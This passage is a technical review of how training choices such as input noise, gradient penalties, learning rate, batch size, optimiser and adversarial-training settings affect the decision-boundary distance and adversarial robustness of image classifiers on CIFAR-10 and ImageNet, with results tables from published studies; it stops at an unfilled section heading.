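Adding random noise to training pictures penalises a boundary that the noise often crosses. By the half-space formula, fewer errors under noise should mean a more distant boundary. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, tested this method on CIFAR-10 against random noise but not worst-case attacks. They trained 20 Wide-ResNets at each noise level, for 30 epochs each. The noise changed each pixel by a random amount up to a fixed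 maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Maximum training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at test noise 0.02 | Accuracy at test noise 0.106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 90.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 91.5% | about 60.7% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 90.6% | 83.8% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 88.2% |

(The paper prints the same averages for training noise of 0.01 and 0.02 at every test level from 0.03 upwards, apparently by mistake. The figure of 60.7% follows from the relative loss of accuracy that it gives separately.)

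Training noise of 0.01 raised average clean accuracy from 91.68% to 91.93%, but the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.3 points. Siedel and colleagues say the difference was not statistically significant and treat it only as a suggestion that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

Noise this weak would also be unlikely to affect the nearest boundary. Its standard deviation is about 0.006 per pixel, so the half-space formula gives a 1% error rate when the boundary is only 0.013 away. The typical distance in standard CIFAR-10 networks can already be ten times that. For the maximum noise of 0.106, the corresponding distance is 0.14, so that much noise could plausibly push the boundary outwards.

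Noise can also guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the prediction, but only for a modified classifier. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, this classifier predicts the class that the underlying network most often assigns to many noisy copies of a picture. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p above one half, the boundary is at least σΦ⁻¹(p) away. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.58.

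### Penalties on input gradients

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the slope of the loss with respect to the picture. At a score of 1, this slope is 18 times as large for the tilted classifier as for the straight one, so the penalty favours the straight classifier.

But a network can also reduce the slope of its loss by becoming more confident. Multiplying the straight classifier's weights by ten raises its score to 10 and makes the slope about 600 times smaller, without moving the boundary. Researchers who measure gains from this kind of penalty therefore need to check for saturated gradients. A penalty on the slopes of the scores doesn't reward this scaling.

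*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the attack and no adversarial training:

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Median ℓ2 boundary distance | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Error at ℓ2 size 0.1 | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| Error at ℓ∞ size 8/255 | 98.9% | 89.8% |

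The median distance rose by about 70%, while clean error rose by less than half a percentage point. Testing only at the standard size of 8/255 would have missed most of this improvement, because both networks misclassified the great majority of pictures at that size. However, the search was imperfect. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, more than ten times the median distance without the penalty, PGD still failed to cause an error on about 6% of pictures for each network.

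In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty was more robust to ℓ2 attacks than an adversarially trained one. The paper supports its distance estimates with randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. GrokAlign's penalty on the slopes of the scores also improved robustness under AutoAttack, though this evidence comes from a much smaller training set.

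### Directions in which the boundary is close

All of these methods have to work with whatever features distinguish the classes in the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, showed that the boundary is close to the data mainly along these features. They measured distance with a version of DeepFool that could change an input only in chosen directions. In one experiment with 100-dimensional data, only one direction separated the classes and the rest contained noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along the useful direction and 12.36 when the search could use any combination of the others.

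For classifiers trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the data along low frequencies (broad patterns) and much further away along high frequencies (fine detail). Swapping the low and high frequencies in the training images broadly swapped the distances too, so the pattern came from the data and not just the architecture.

On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a new network on pictures with the high frequencies removed. It was almost insensitive to those frequencies, yet its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was only about 3% lower. The original network, which had learned to use fine detail, classified only 27% of the filtered pictures correctly.

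These results only partly fit boundary tilting. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers also never tilted along directions in which the training data did not vary at all. But tilting along low-variance directions doesn't readily explain why the boundary in ImageNet networks is closest along broad patterns, which account for most of the variation in natural pictures. Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most at high frequencies, which fits better with a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that such training removes the tilt.

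Small changes to the training data can also move the boundary a long way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset in which a network could separate the classes using either of two features. One feature had the value ε for one class and −ε for the other. The other placed the classes in alternating bands 10 apart, so a boundary between the bands could stay 5 away from every example. For ε below 0.2, the network used the bands. Once ε passed 0.5, it abruptly switched to the simpler feature, which allows a distance of at most ε. Moving the training examples by a few tenths could therefore cut the available distance about tenfold, although test accuracy was 100% in both cases. At smaller values of ε, adding weight decay of 0.001 prevented the network from learning the task rather than making it use the simpler feature, and training accuracy stayed at 50%.

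They saw a local version of this effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They altered 100 training images with DeepFool, kept the original labels, and briefly continued training. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the directions DeepFool had changed them, but it did not move by a comparable amount around 1,000 unaltered images. Test accuracy was 90% before and after.

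## What do learning rate, batch size, momentum and the choice of optimiser change?

Weight decay acts on a batch-normalised network mostly through the effective learning rate, so one might expect the learning rate itself to matter more. In theory, larger steps should make a classifier harder to perturb, but the evidence supports only parts of that theory. The clearest measurements are for the optimiser. SGD leaves the decision boundary somewhat further from the data than Adam or RMSProp does, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The results for learning rate and batch size depend on the attack and on how much training the network received.

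### From large steps to flat minima

The theory is that larger steps or smaller batches lead to flatter minima, which make the loss smoother in the input, so a picture must change more before its predicted class flips.

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss along that direction is ½aθ², where a is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. At η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies θ by −0.5, which brings the weights closer to the minimum. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, which moves them further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η, which is 20 at η = 0.1 and 20,000 at η = 0.0001.

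This limit is exact for a quadratic loss, but for neural networks the evidence is experimental. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the final sharpness under full-batch gradient descent scales inversely with the learning rate. The gradient noise from small batches also drives the weights out of narrow minima, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2018 that raising the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, tends to lower sharpness.

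The effect of momentum is harder to predict. Momentum lengthens the long-run step, but it also raises the maximum sharpness at which gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss, from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η, where η is the learning rate and μ is the momentum coefficient. At μ = 0.9, gradient descent can settle in a minimum almost twice as sharp as it could without momentum.

### From flat weights to a smooth input

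The first layer multiplies the picture x by a table of weights W, so a change in W and a change in x both reach the rest of the network through the product Wx. For a fully connected first layer and a single example, it follows that

σₓ ≤ (‖W‖² / ‖x‖²) σ_θ,

where σₓ is the largest curvature of the loss as the picture changes, σ_θ is the largest curvature as the weights change, and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1. Flat weights therefore guarantee a smooth input only if ‖W‖ stays moderate.

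The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because a network with sharp weights can still be smooth in the input. With rectified linear units, multiplying W by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction and σₓ unchanged but changes the sharpness. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this point about flatness in 2017.

Zimmer and Karame treat the two curvatures as rising and falling together. To support this, they measured input curvature on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it was larger in networks trained at lower learning rates. This is direct evidence that the learning rate affects input smoothness, but not that flatness is the cause.

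### From a smooth input to a distant boundary

For the last link, they use a bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019:

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ c/(g·u).

Here δ is the smallest change to the picture that raises the loss to a threshold t at which the class flips, and c is t minus the current loss. The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, σ is the largest input curvature (σₓ above), and u is the unit vector in the direction of that curvature. The bound uses a quadratic approximation to the loss around the picture.

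Let c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2. With σ = 0.5, the change must have a length of at least 0.375. With σ = 2, the lower bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is nearer, and σ does not appear in the upper bound. Doubling the slope ‖g‖ to 4 at σ = 0.5 also reduces the lower bound, from 0.375 to 0.23. The link therefore depends on assuming that c and g stay about the same when the hyperparameters change, but training usually changes both.

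A classifier's confidence can change its input curvature without moving its boundary. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) gave x a score of 20, and its boundary was 4 away. With the logistic loss, its input curvature at x is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Halving w and b lowers the score to 10 and makes the curvature about 5,500 times as large, but the boundary stays in the same place. For the original classifier, the bound places the distance of 4 between a huge negative number and about 67 million. A very confident network likewise has a smooth loss around its training pictures, wherever its boundary lies.

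Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They find that flatness implies robustness only in a small neighbourhood of an input. Further out, the loss has to curve sharply for the classifier to stay robust. Adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence.

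Even the local guarantee needs correcting, because it omits the slope of the loss at individual examples (Opazo, 2026, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*). At a minimum of the training loss, these slopes average to zero over the training set, but each one need not be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two with one label and one with the other. The best fit gives the more common label a probability of 2/3. Moving x to 0.99 then raises the loss of an example with that label by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

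The omission matters in trained networks too. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test pictures, and changed the features that enter the last layer by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction. The omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Opazo's corrected bound on the rise in loss is

‖d‖‖g_h‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖²,

where d is the change in the features, g_h is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. It still covers only the last layer. To turn it into a bound on changes to the picture, one must also know how fast the features can change with the pixels.

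### The learning rate under two limited attacks

In their main experiments, Zimmer and Karame varied one hyperparameter at a time. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD for up to 200 epochs, stopping early when appropriate, and set aside 20% of the training images for validation. By default, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve, with weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128.

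They attacked 1,000 test pictures with a transfer attack and a query attack, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. For the transfer attack, they searched for changes that fooled ten substitute networks with various architectures, all trained with the default settings, and then tested the changed pictures on the target network. The query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per picture.

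| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 removed all resistance to the transfer attack but doubled accuracy under the query attack. Higher clean accuracy explains part of that doubling, but the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correctly classified under the query attack also rose, from about 16% to 27%.

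Both columns show how hard an error was to find with limited information, not how far the pictures were from the decision boundary. The transfer attack never adapts to the target, and Square Attack had 500 queries, a tenth of its usual number in AutoAttack. Su and colleagues reduced a standard ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy with ten steps of PGD at the same perturbation size, so most of the pictures that survived here probably also had an error within 8/255 that the attack missed.

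Accuracy under query attack also varies when the settings are fixed. The default single network appears in four of Zimmer and Karame's sweeps, with accuracies of 0.26, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.34. That spread of 0.08 is far larger than the sampling error for 1,000 pictures, and about as large as the range between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.4. Accuracy is clearly low at a learning rate of 0.0001, but this variation makes it unclear whether ordinary learning rates differ from one another.

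### Why the two attacks disagree

A transfer attack succeeds if the target and the substitutes are vulnerable in similar directions. Zimmer and Karame measured this by comparing the input gradients of their networks with those of a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1. At high learning rates, the median cosine between the gradients was around 0.25, well above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in 3,072 dimensions. As the learning rate fell, the median approached zero. A query attack doesn't need this similarity because it tests each change on the target. A smoother loss may make the target more resistant to query attacks because the search has to make larger changes.

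The measured similarity explains the result better than their theory does. They bound the chance of a successful transfer by a sum with one term for each network. The target's term is

ξ / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²),

where ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ is the lowest loss it gives to any wrong label, B is the steepest slope of its loss and S is the highest similarity between the two networks' gradients. (B here has nothing to do with batch size.) Zimmer and Karame conclude that a less smooth target lowers the bound. But a less smooth target has a larger σ, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. Their conclusion therefore depends on S falling far enough to compensate. A fall from 0.25 to 0 changes the factor in brackets only from 1.79 to 1.71.

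A simpler explanation is that the target resists the attack when it is trained differently enough from the substitutes. The result for very strong weight decay fits this explanation better than the one based on smoothness. Raising weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.01 should make the network smoother and so easier to attack by transfer, but accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 0.00 to 0.11. If an attacker also trained the substitutes at a low learning rate and the resistance disappeared, it would have come from the mismatch in training and not from any property of the target alone.

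### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

The other sweeps for a single network show no steady trend under the query attack:

| Setting | Value | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.000001 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
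| | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Batch size | 32 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| | 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| | 1,024 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| | 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Zimmer and Karame conclude from these results that higher weight decay, lower momentum and smaller batches improve resistance to query attacks. But for a single network, the differences mostly fall within the spread of results at the default setting. The clear exceptions are the most extreme values of weight decay and momentum, which also lower clean accuracy by more than ten points.

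Resistance to the transfer attack increased with very low weight decay, very large batches and low learning rates. All three reduce how much a network learns in a fixed number of epochs. With 40,000 training pictures, 200 epochs give about 62,500 updates at a batch size of 128, but only about 3,900 at 2,048. In these sweeps, no single network with a clean accuracy above 0.93 scored more than 0.02 under the transfer attack.

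A genetic search over 100 combinations found a compromise at a learning rate of 0.13, weight decay of 0.00002, momentum of 0.87 and a batch size of 1,024. That network reached 0.87 clean accuracy, 0.51 under the transfer attack and 0.30 under the query attack. Its accuracy under the query attack was no better than the default network's results, so it improved only against the transfer attack. An adversarially trained network reached 0.69 under the transfer attack and 0.68 under the query attack, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

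### Ensembles and ImageNet

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks. Zimmer and Karame built one from seven networks, each trained on the full training set from different starting weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, its accuracy under the query attack was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for one network. Its accuracy under the transfer attack stayed at 0.00.

Training each network on a separate part of the data also helped against the transfer attack. With seven equal parts and a learning rate of 0.1, the ensemble scored 0.63 under the transfer attack and 0.41 under the query attack, but clean accuracy fell to 0.86. Each network trained on fewer than 6,000 pictures, so this setting again changes both similarity and the amount of training.

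The learning rate had its largest effects on ensembles of three networks trained on separate parts of the training data. Under the transfer attack, accuracy fell from 0.66 at a learning rate of 0.001 to 0.02 at 0.2. Under the query attack, it rose from 0.20 at 0.0001 to 0.48 at 0.1. The paper's abstract reports these differences as improvements of 64% and 28%, meaning percentage points. Trends were similar when the networks were given unequal shares of each class.

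On ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased clean accuracy from 0.47 to 0.69. Accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.11 under the transfer attack but rose from 0.12 to 0.34 under the query attack. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain under the query attack, since the share of correctly classified pictures that survived it also rose, from about 26% to 49%. Raising the learning rate further, to 0.4, lowered accuracy under the query attack to 0.31. In an ensemble of five MobileNetV2 networks, a smaller architecture, accuracy under this attack peaked at 0.42 with a learning rate of 0.02 and was 0.34 at 0.1.

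### Batch size or amount of training?

Earlier work on batch size used gradient-based attacks. Zhewei Yao and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained with larger batches had sharper minima and lower accuracy on inputs perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. They concluded that large batches make networks fragile. But they kept the initial learning rate at 0.01 for every batch size, so networks trained with larger batches also received fewer updates of the same size.

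A 2020 follow-up without weight decay partly separated these choices. The researchers trained small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one set of runs they kept the learning rate at 0.01, and in another they raised it in proportion to the batch size. With a fixed learning rate, larger batches usually reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and sharpness rose, as Yao and colleagues had found. When the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, all three measures hardly changed. The same pattern appeared under a 40-step PGD attack.

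This fits the theory that η/B controls flatness and flatness controls robustness, but it fits another explanation equally well: the networks with large batches may have kept their robustness because they received as much training as the others. Larger batches mean proportionally fewer updates, so keeping η/B fixed also keeps the learning rate times the number of updates constant.

For a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed learning rate, larger batches led to sharper minima but higher accuracy under both attacks. This result counts against flatness as the explanation and means that sharpness alone can't predict which network is easier to perturb.

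Momentum followed the same pattern as batch size. At a fixed learning rate, raising it from 0 towards 0.9 lowered sharpness and usually improved both clean and robust accuracy. At a fixed ratio it made little difference. This suggests that momentum helps mainly when training would otherwise be too slow, which would also explain why values between 0.8 and 0.95 had no visible effect on Zimmer and Karame's well-trained single networks. (Adversarial training has its own sensitivity to batch size.)

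### SGD against Adam and RMSProp

Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient, so a weight with small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared both optimisers with SGD on seven image datasets. They trained three networks per setting for 200 epochs, without weight decay or batch normalisation, and chose each optimiser's learning rate by validation accuracy. They tested the networks with Gaussian noise and the attacks from Croce and Hein's paper, at several sizes suited to standard training.

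On CIFAR-10 the results, in per cent, were:

| Test | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.007 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| ℓ2 attack, size 0.1 | 67.4 | 64.0 | 60.1 |
| ℓ2 attack, size 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| ℓ∞ attack, size 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack, size 4/255 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Linear interpolation between the table's two ℓ2 results gives a median boundary distance of roughly 0.16 for SGD, 0.14 for Adam and 0.13 for RMSProp. At 4/255, half the standard size, the attacks appear to defeat all three networks equally.

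The ranking was similar on the other datasets, with a few exceptions at small perturbation sizes. The gap under noise was sometimes much larger. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under noise with a variance of 0.05 was 67% with SGD and less than 30% with the other two optimisers. Saturated gradients cannot produce a gap under random noise, so the gap is good evidence that the optimiser changed the classifier itself.

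Batch normalisation lowered robustness to most of the stronger perturbations for all three optimisers, but SGD still did best on most tests. On CIFAR-10, the same estimate gives median distances of about 0.14 for SGD, 0.12 for Adam and 0.11 for RMSProp. SGD also did better on an audio dataset. With a pre-trained vision transformer, the optimisers differed by only about one percentage point under the weakest ℓ2 attack. However, Ma and colleagues trained only the transformer's final layers, so the choice of optimiser could have little effect on its features.

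Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD made no consistent difference. Under the middle-sized ℓ2 attack, accuracy rose by about five points on Imagenette, fell by three or four on two other datasets and hardly changed on CIFAR-10. The learning rate stayed the same, so momentum made the long-run step ten times as large. If larger steps generally moved the boundary outwards, accuracy under attack should have risen more consistently.

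### Directions that the training data leave free

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between optimisers to how they handle information the task doesn't need. They split the training pictures into frequency components, from broad patterns to fine detail, and removed more than half of them. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed high. A network can therefore classify well whether or not it responds to the removed components, and standard training places few limits on its response.

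They then added noise of the same average strength to each of ten frequency bands, one at a time. Noise in the lowest band harmed all networks about equally. Its effect on networks trained with SGD faded quickly as the frequency rose, but those trained with Adam and RMSProp remained sensitive in the higher bands. On CIFAR-100, the damage was greatest in the upper-middle bands.

A linear example shows how an optimiser can create this sensitivity. Suppose all examples of one class lie at (4, 1) and all those of the other lie at (−4, −1). The data never vary along the direction (1, −4), so that direction doesn't help a classifier separate the classes. Every gradient is a multiple of (4, 1), so gradient descent from zero produces weights that are also a multiple of (4, 1). The resulting boundary is √17, or about 4.12, from each example, which is the largest distance possible.

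Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. It produces weights proportional to (1, 1), so the classifier's output also changes when the input moves along (1, −4). The boundary is 5/√2, or 3.54, from each example. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but the boundary from sign descent is 14% closer to the examples.

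Ma and colleagues analyse a regression problem with three inputs in the same way. Gradient descent leaves the weight on the unused frequency at its initial value, while sign descent increases it and can't later undo the increase. In their simulation, the squared length of the weights was 14.6% higher under sign descent, which corresponds to about 7% less tolerance to an ℓ2 change in the input. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs another problem in which the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

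It is less certain that these results for linear models carry over to deep networks. For each trained network, Ma and colleagues computed an upper bound on how fast its output can change with the input. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. But on CIFAR-100 the bounds were 40.4 for SGD, 41.9 for Adam and 41.7 for RMSProp, a difference of less than 4%, while average accuracy under perturbation differed by eight to ten percentage points. The bound also doesn't account for the size of the score margin.

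The results with band-limited noise are better evidence because they test the trained networks directly. They are compatible with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that the boundary of ImageNet networks lies closest along low frequencies. The boundary can be closest along low frequencies for every optimiser and still be closer along high frequencies for Adam than for SGD. Ma (2025) includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, and concludes that the optimiser and the properties of the dataset have to be considered together.

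### Sharpness-aware minimisation and newer optimisers

If flat minima helped, an optimiser that seeks them should produce more robust networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with two gradients per update. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

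θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, without reducing clean accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports a notable robustness gain over optimisers such as Adam and attributes it to features that survive perturbation better.

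A linear classifier shows how SAM relates to adversarial training. Moving the weights by ρ can lower an example's score margin by ρ‖x‖, whereas moving the input by ε can lower it by ε‖w‖. For one example, SAM therefore acts like training on input changes of size

ε = ρ‖x‖ / ‖w‖.

With ρ = 0.05 and both x and w of length 5, this is 0.05. If the weights grow tenfold, it shrinks to 0.005, so SAM's protection fades as the network becomes more confident. Wei and colleagues find that SAM and adversarial training differ in perturbation strength, and suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute when some loss of robustness is acceptable. Gains from SAM, like those from gradient penalties, need to be checked for saturated gradients.

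Research on other kinds of robustness has also considered flatness. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) connects it to data augmentation, but finds that not every augmentation leads to flatter minima or greater robustness. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates help networks classify examples that break a misleading pattern in the training data, such as a cow photographed on a beach when most cows in the data stand on grass. Such a picture is not a slightly altered version of another one, so this benefit is little evidence of how large learning rates affect boundary distance.

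Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the update to each weight matrix orthogonal so that no single direction dominates. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that it gave more robust networks than AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Muon was competitive with SGD in several settings but did worse than SGD on vision transformers. SGD's advantage over adaptive methods therefore also appears under adversarial training, but the link between step size and sharpness may not hold there. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng (2026) finds that sharpness can go through two stages, unlike its behaviour near the 2/η limit in standard training.

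## Do the same settings matter when the model is trained on perturbed inputs?

The same settings matter more when the model is trained on perturbed inputs. In adversarial training, a change in weight decay that hardly affects clean accuracy can move robust accuracy by several percentage points, and training for too long can undo much of the gain in robustness. These effects are as large as many of the improvements credited to new training methods, so comparisons between methods mean little unless the other settings match.

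### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with the worst altered version that an attack can find within a set distance. It seeks the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, ℓ is the loss and δ is the change to picture xᵢ. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For each batch, they run a few PGD steps against the current network, then update the weights using the altered pictures.

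The adversarial loss depends directly on where the boundary lies. The tilted and straight classifiers described earlier both give every example a score of 1, but if each example may move by 0.1, the worst-case score is 0.9 for the straight classifier and −0.8 for the tilted one. Any hyperparameter that changes how well a network minimises this loss, or how well the result carries over to new pictures, therefore changes robust accuracy. The effects are also easier to see than in standard training, because adversarially trained networks keep a useful share of their accuracy at the usual perturbation size of 8/255.

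### Perturbation size, attack steps and the share of altered pictures

Adversarial training adds hyperparameters of its own. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied two of them together: the perturbation size ε used in training and the share of each batch that the attack alters. They trained ten networks for each of the 50 combinations of five sizes and ten shares, first on MNIST and then on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tested all the networks with PGD at a fixed ε of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN.

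Robust accuracy generally rose with the share of training pictures altered and the size of the perturbation, then fell sharply when both were high. In a grid search over 50 combinations, the best robust accuracy on MNIST was 93.4%, with 86% of pictures altered and a perturbation size of 0.49, well above the size used in testing. SVHN had several separate peaks. The highest was 40.0%, with 48% of pictures altered and a size of 0.049, but clean accuracy there was only 70.9%. Another peak, with 22% altered and a size of 0.032, had almost the same robust accuracy (38.3%) and a clean accuracy of 85.6%. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the sharp fall to networks too small to fit such strongly altered data.

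On ImageNet, training only on perturbed images gave more resistance to a long attack than training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained 152-layer ResNets at a perturbation size of 16/255 and tested them with a PGD attack aimed at a randomly chosen class. Against 2,000 attack steps, the network trained only on perturbed images was 39.2% accurate, and the one trained on the mix was 20.9% accurate. Against ten steps, the network trained on the mix did better, 56.2% to 52.5%, so testing with only the short attack would have favored the network that was less resistant to the long one.

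Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which has to use one set of averages for both clean and altered pictures, although their statistics differ. Keeping separate averages for each kind raised the mixed network's accuracy from 20.9% to 38.3%. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that treats each picture separately raised it to 39.0%. They also note that mixed training can work without these changes on small datasets or with smaller perturbations, so the SVHN and ImageNet results are compatible.

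The number of attack steps used in training also affects robustness. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks, mostly Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, to compare such choices in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Accuracy under a strong mixture of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, was 33.5% after training with one step, 47.8% with two, 50.8% with ten and 51.3% with sixteen. Most of the gain came from the second step, while every added step increases the computation needed for training.

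### Robust overfitting

In standard training, clean accuracy usually holds steady or improves if training continues after the network has fitted its data. Robust accuracy in adversarial training often does not. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end. Over the same epochs, the loss on altered training pictures kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

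| Dataset | Best, ℓ∞ | End of training, ℓ∞ | Best, ℓ2 | End of training, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

(The final ImageNet figure for the ℓ∞ norm varied by almost nine points over the last five epochs.)

In Mickisch and colleagues' experiments, the distance between inputs and the decision boundary mostly held steady during adversarial training, but 40 epochs on easy greyscale images may be too little to reveal a decline.

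The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the best checkpoint. For a ResNet-18 this gave 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. Other remedies mostly did worse when training ran to the end:

| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | End of training | Best checkpoint |
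|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Weight decay (ℓ2) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout, which masks a square of each picture | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra pictures, labelled by a classifier | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only the extra pictures clearly improved the best checkpoint. Their final average was lower because robust accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

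Smoother learning rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting either. With them, robust accuracy rose and fell over more epochs and peaked lower than with a sudden cut in the learning rate. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but it still fell between the two. Longer training and larger networks both make it easier to fit the training set, but only longer training reduced robust accuracy.

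### What later work found about causes and remedies

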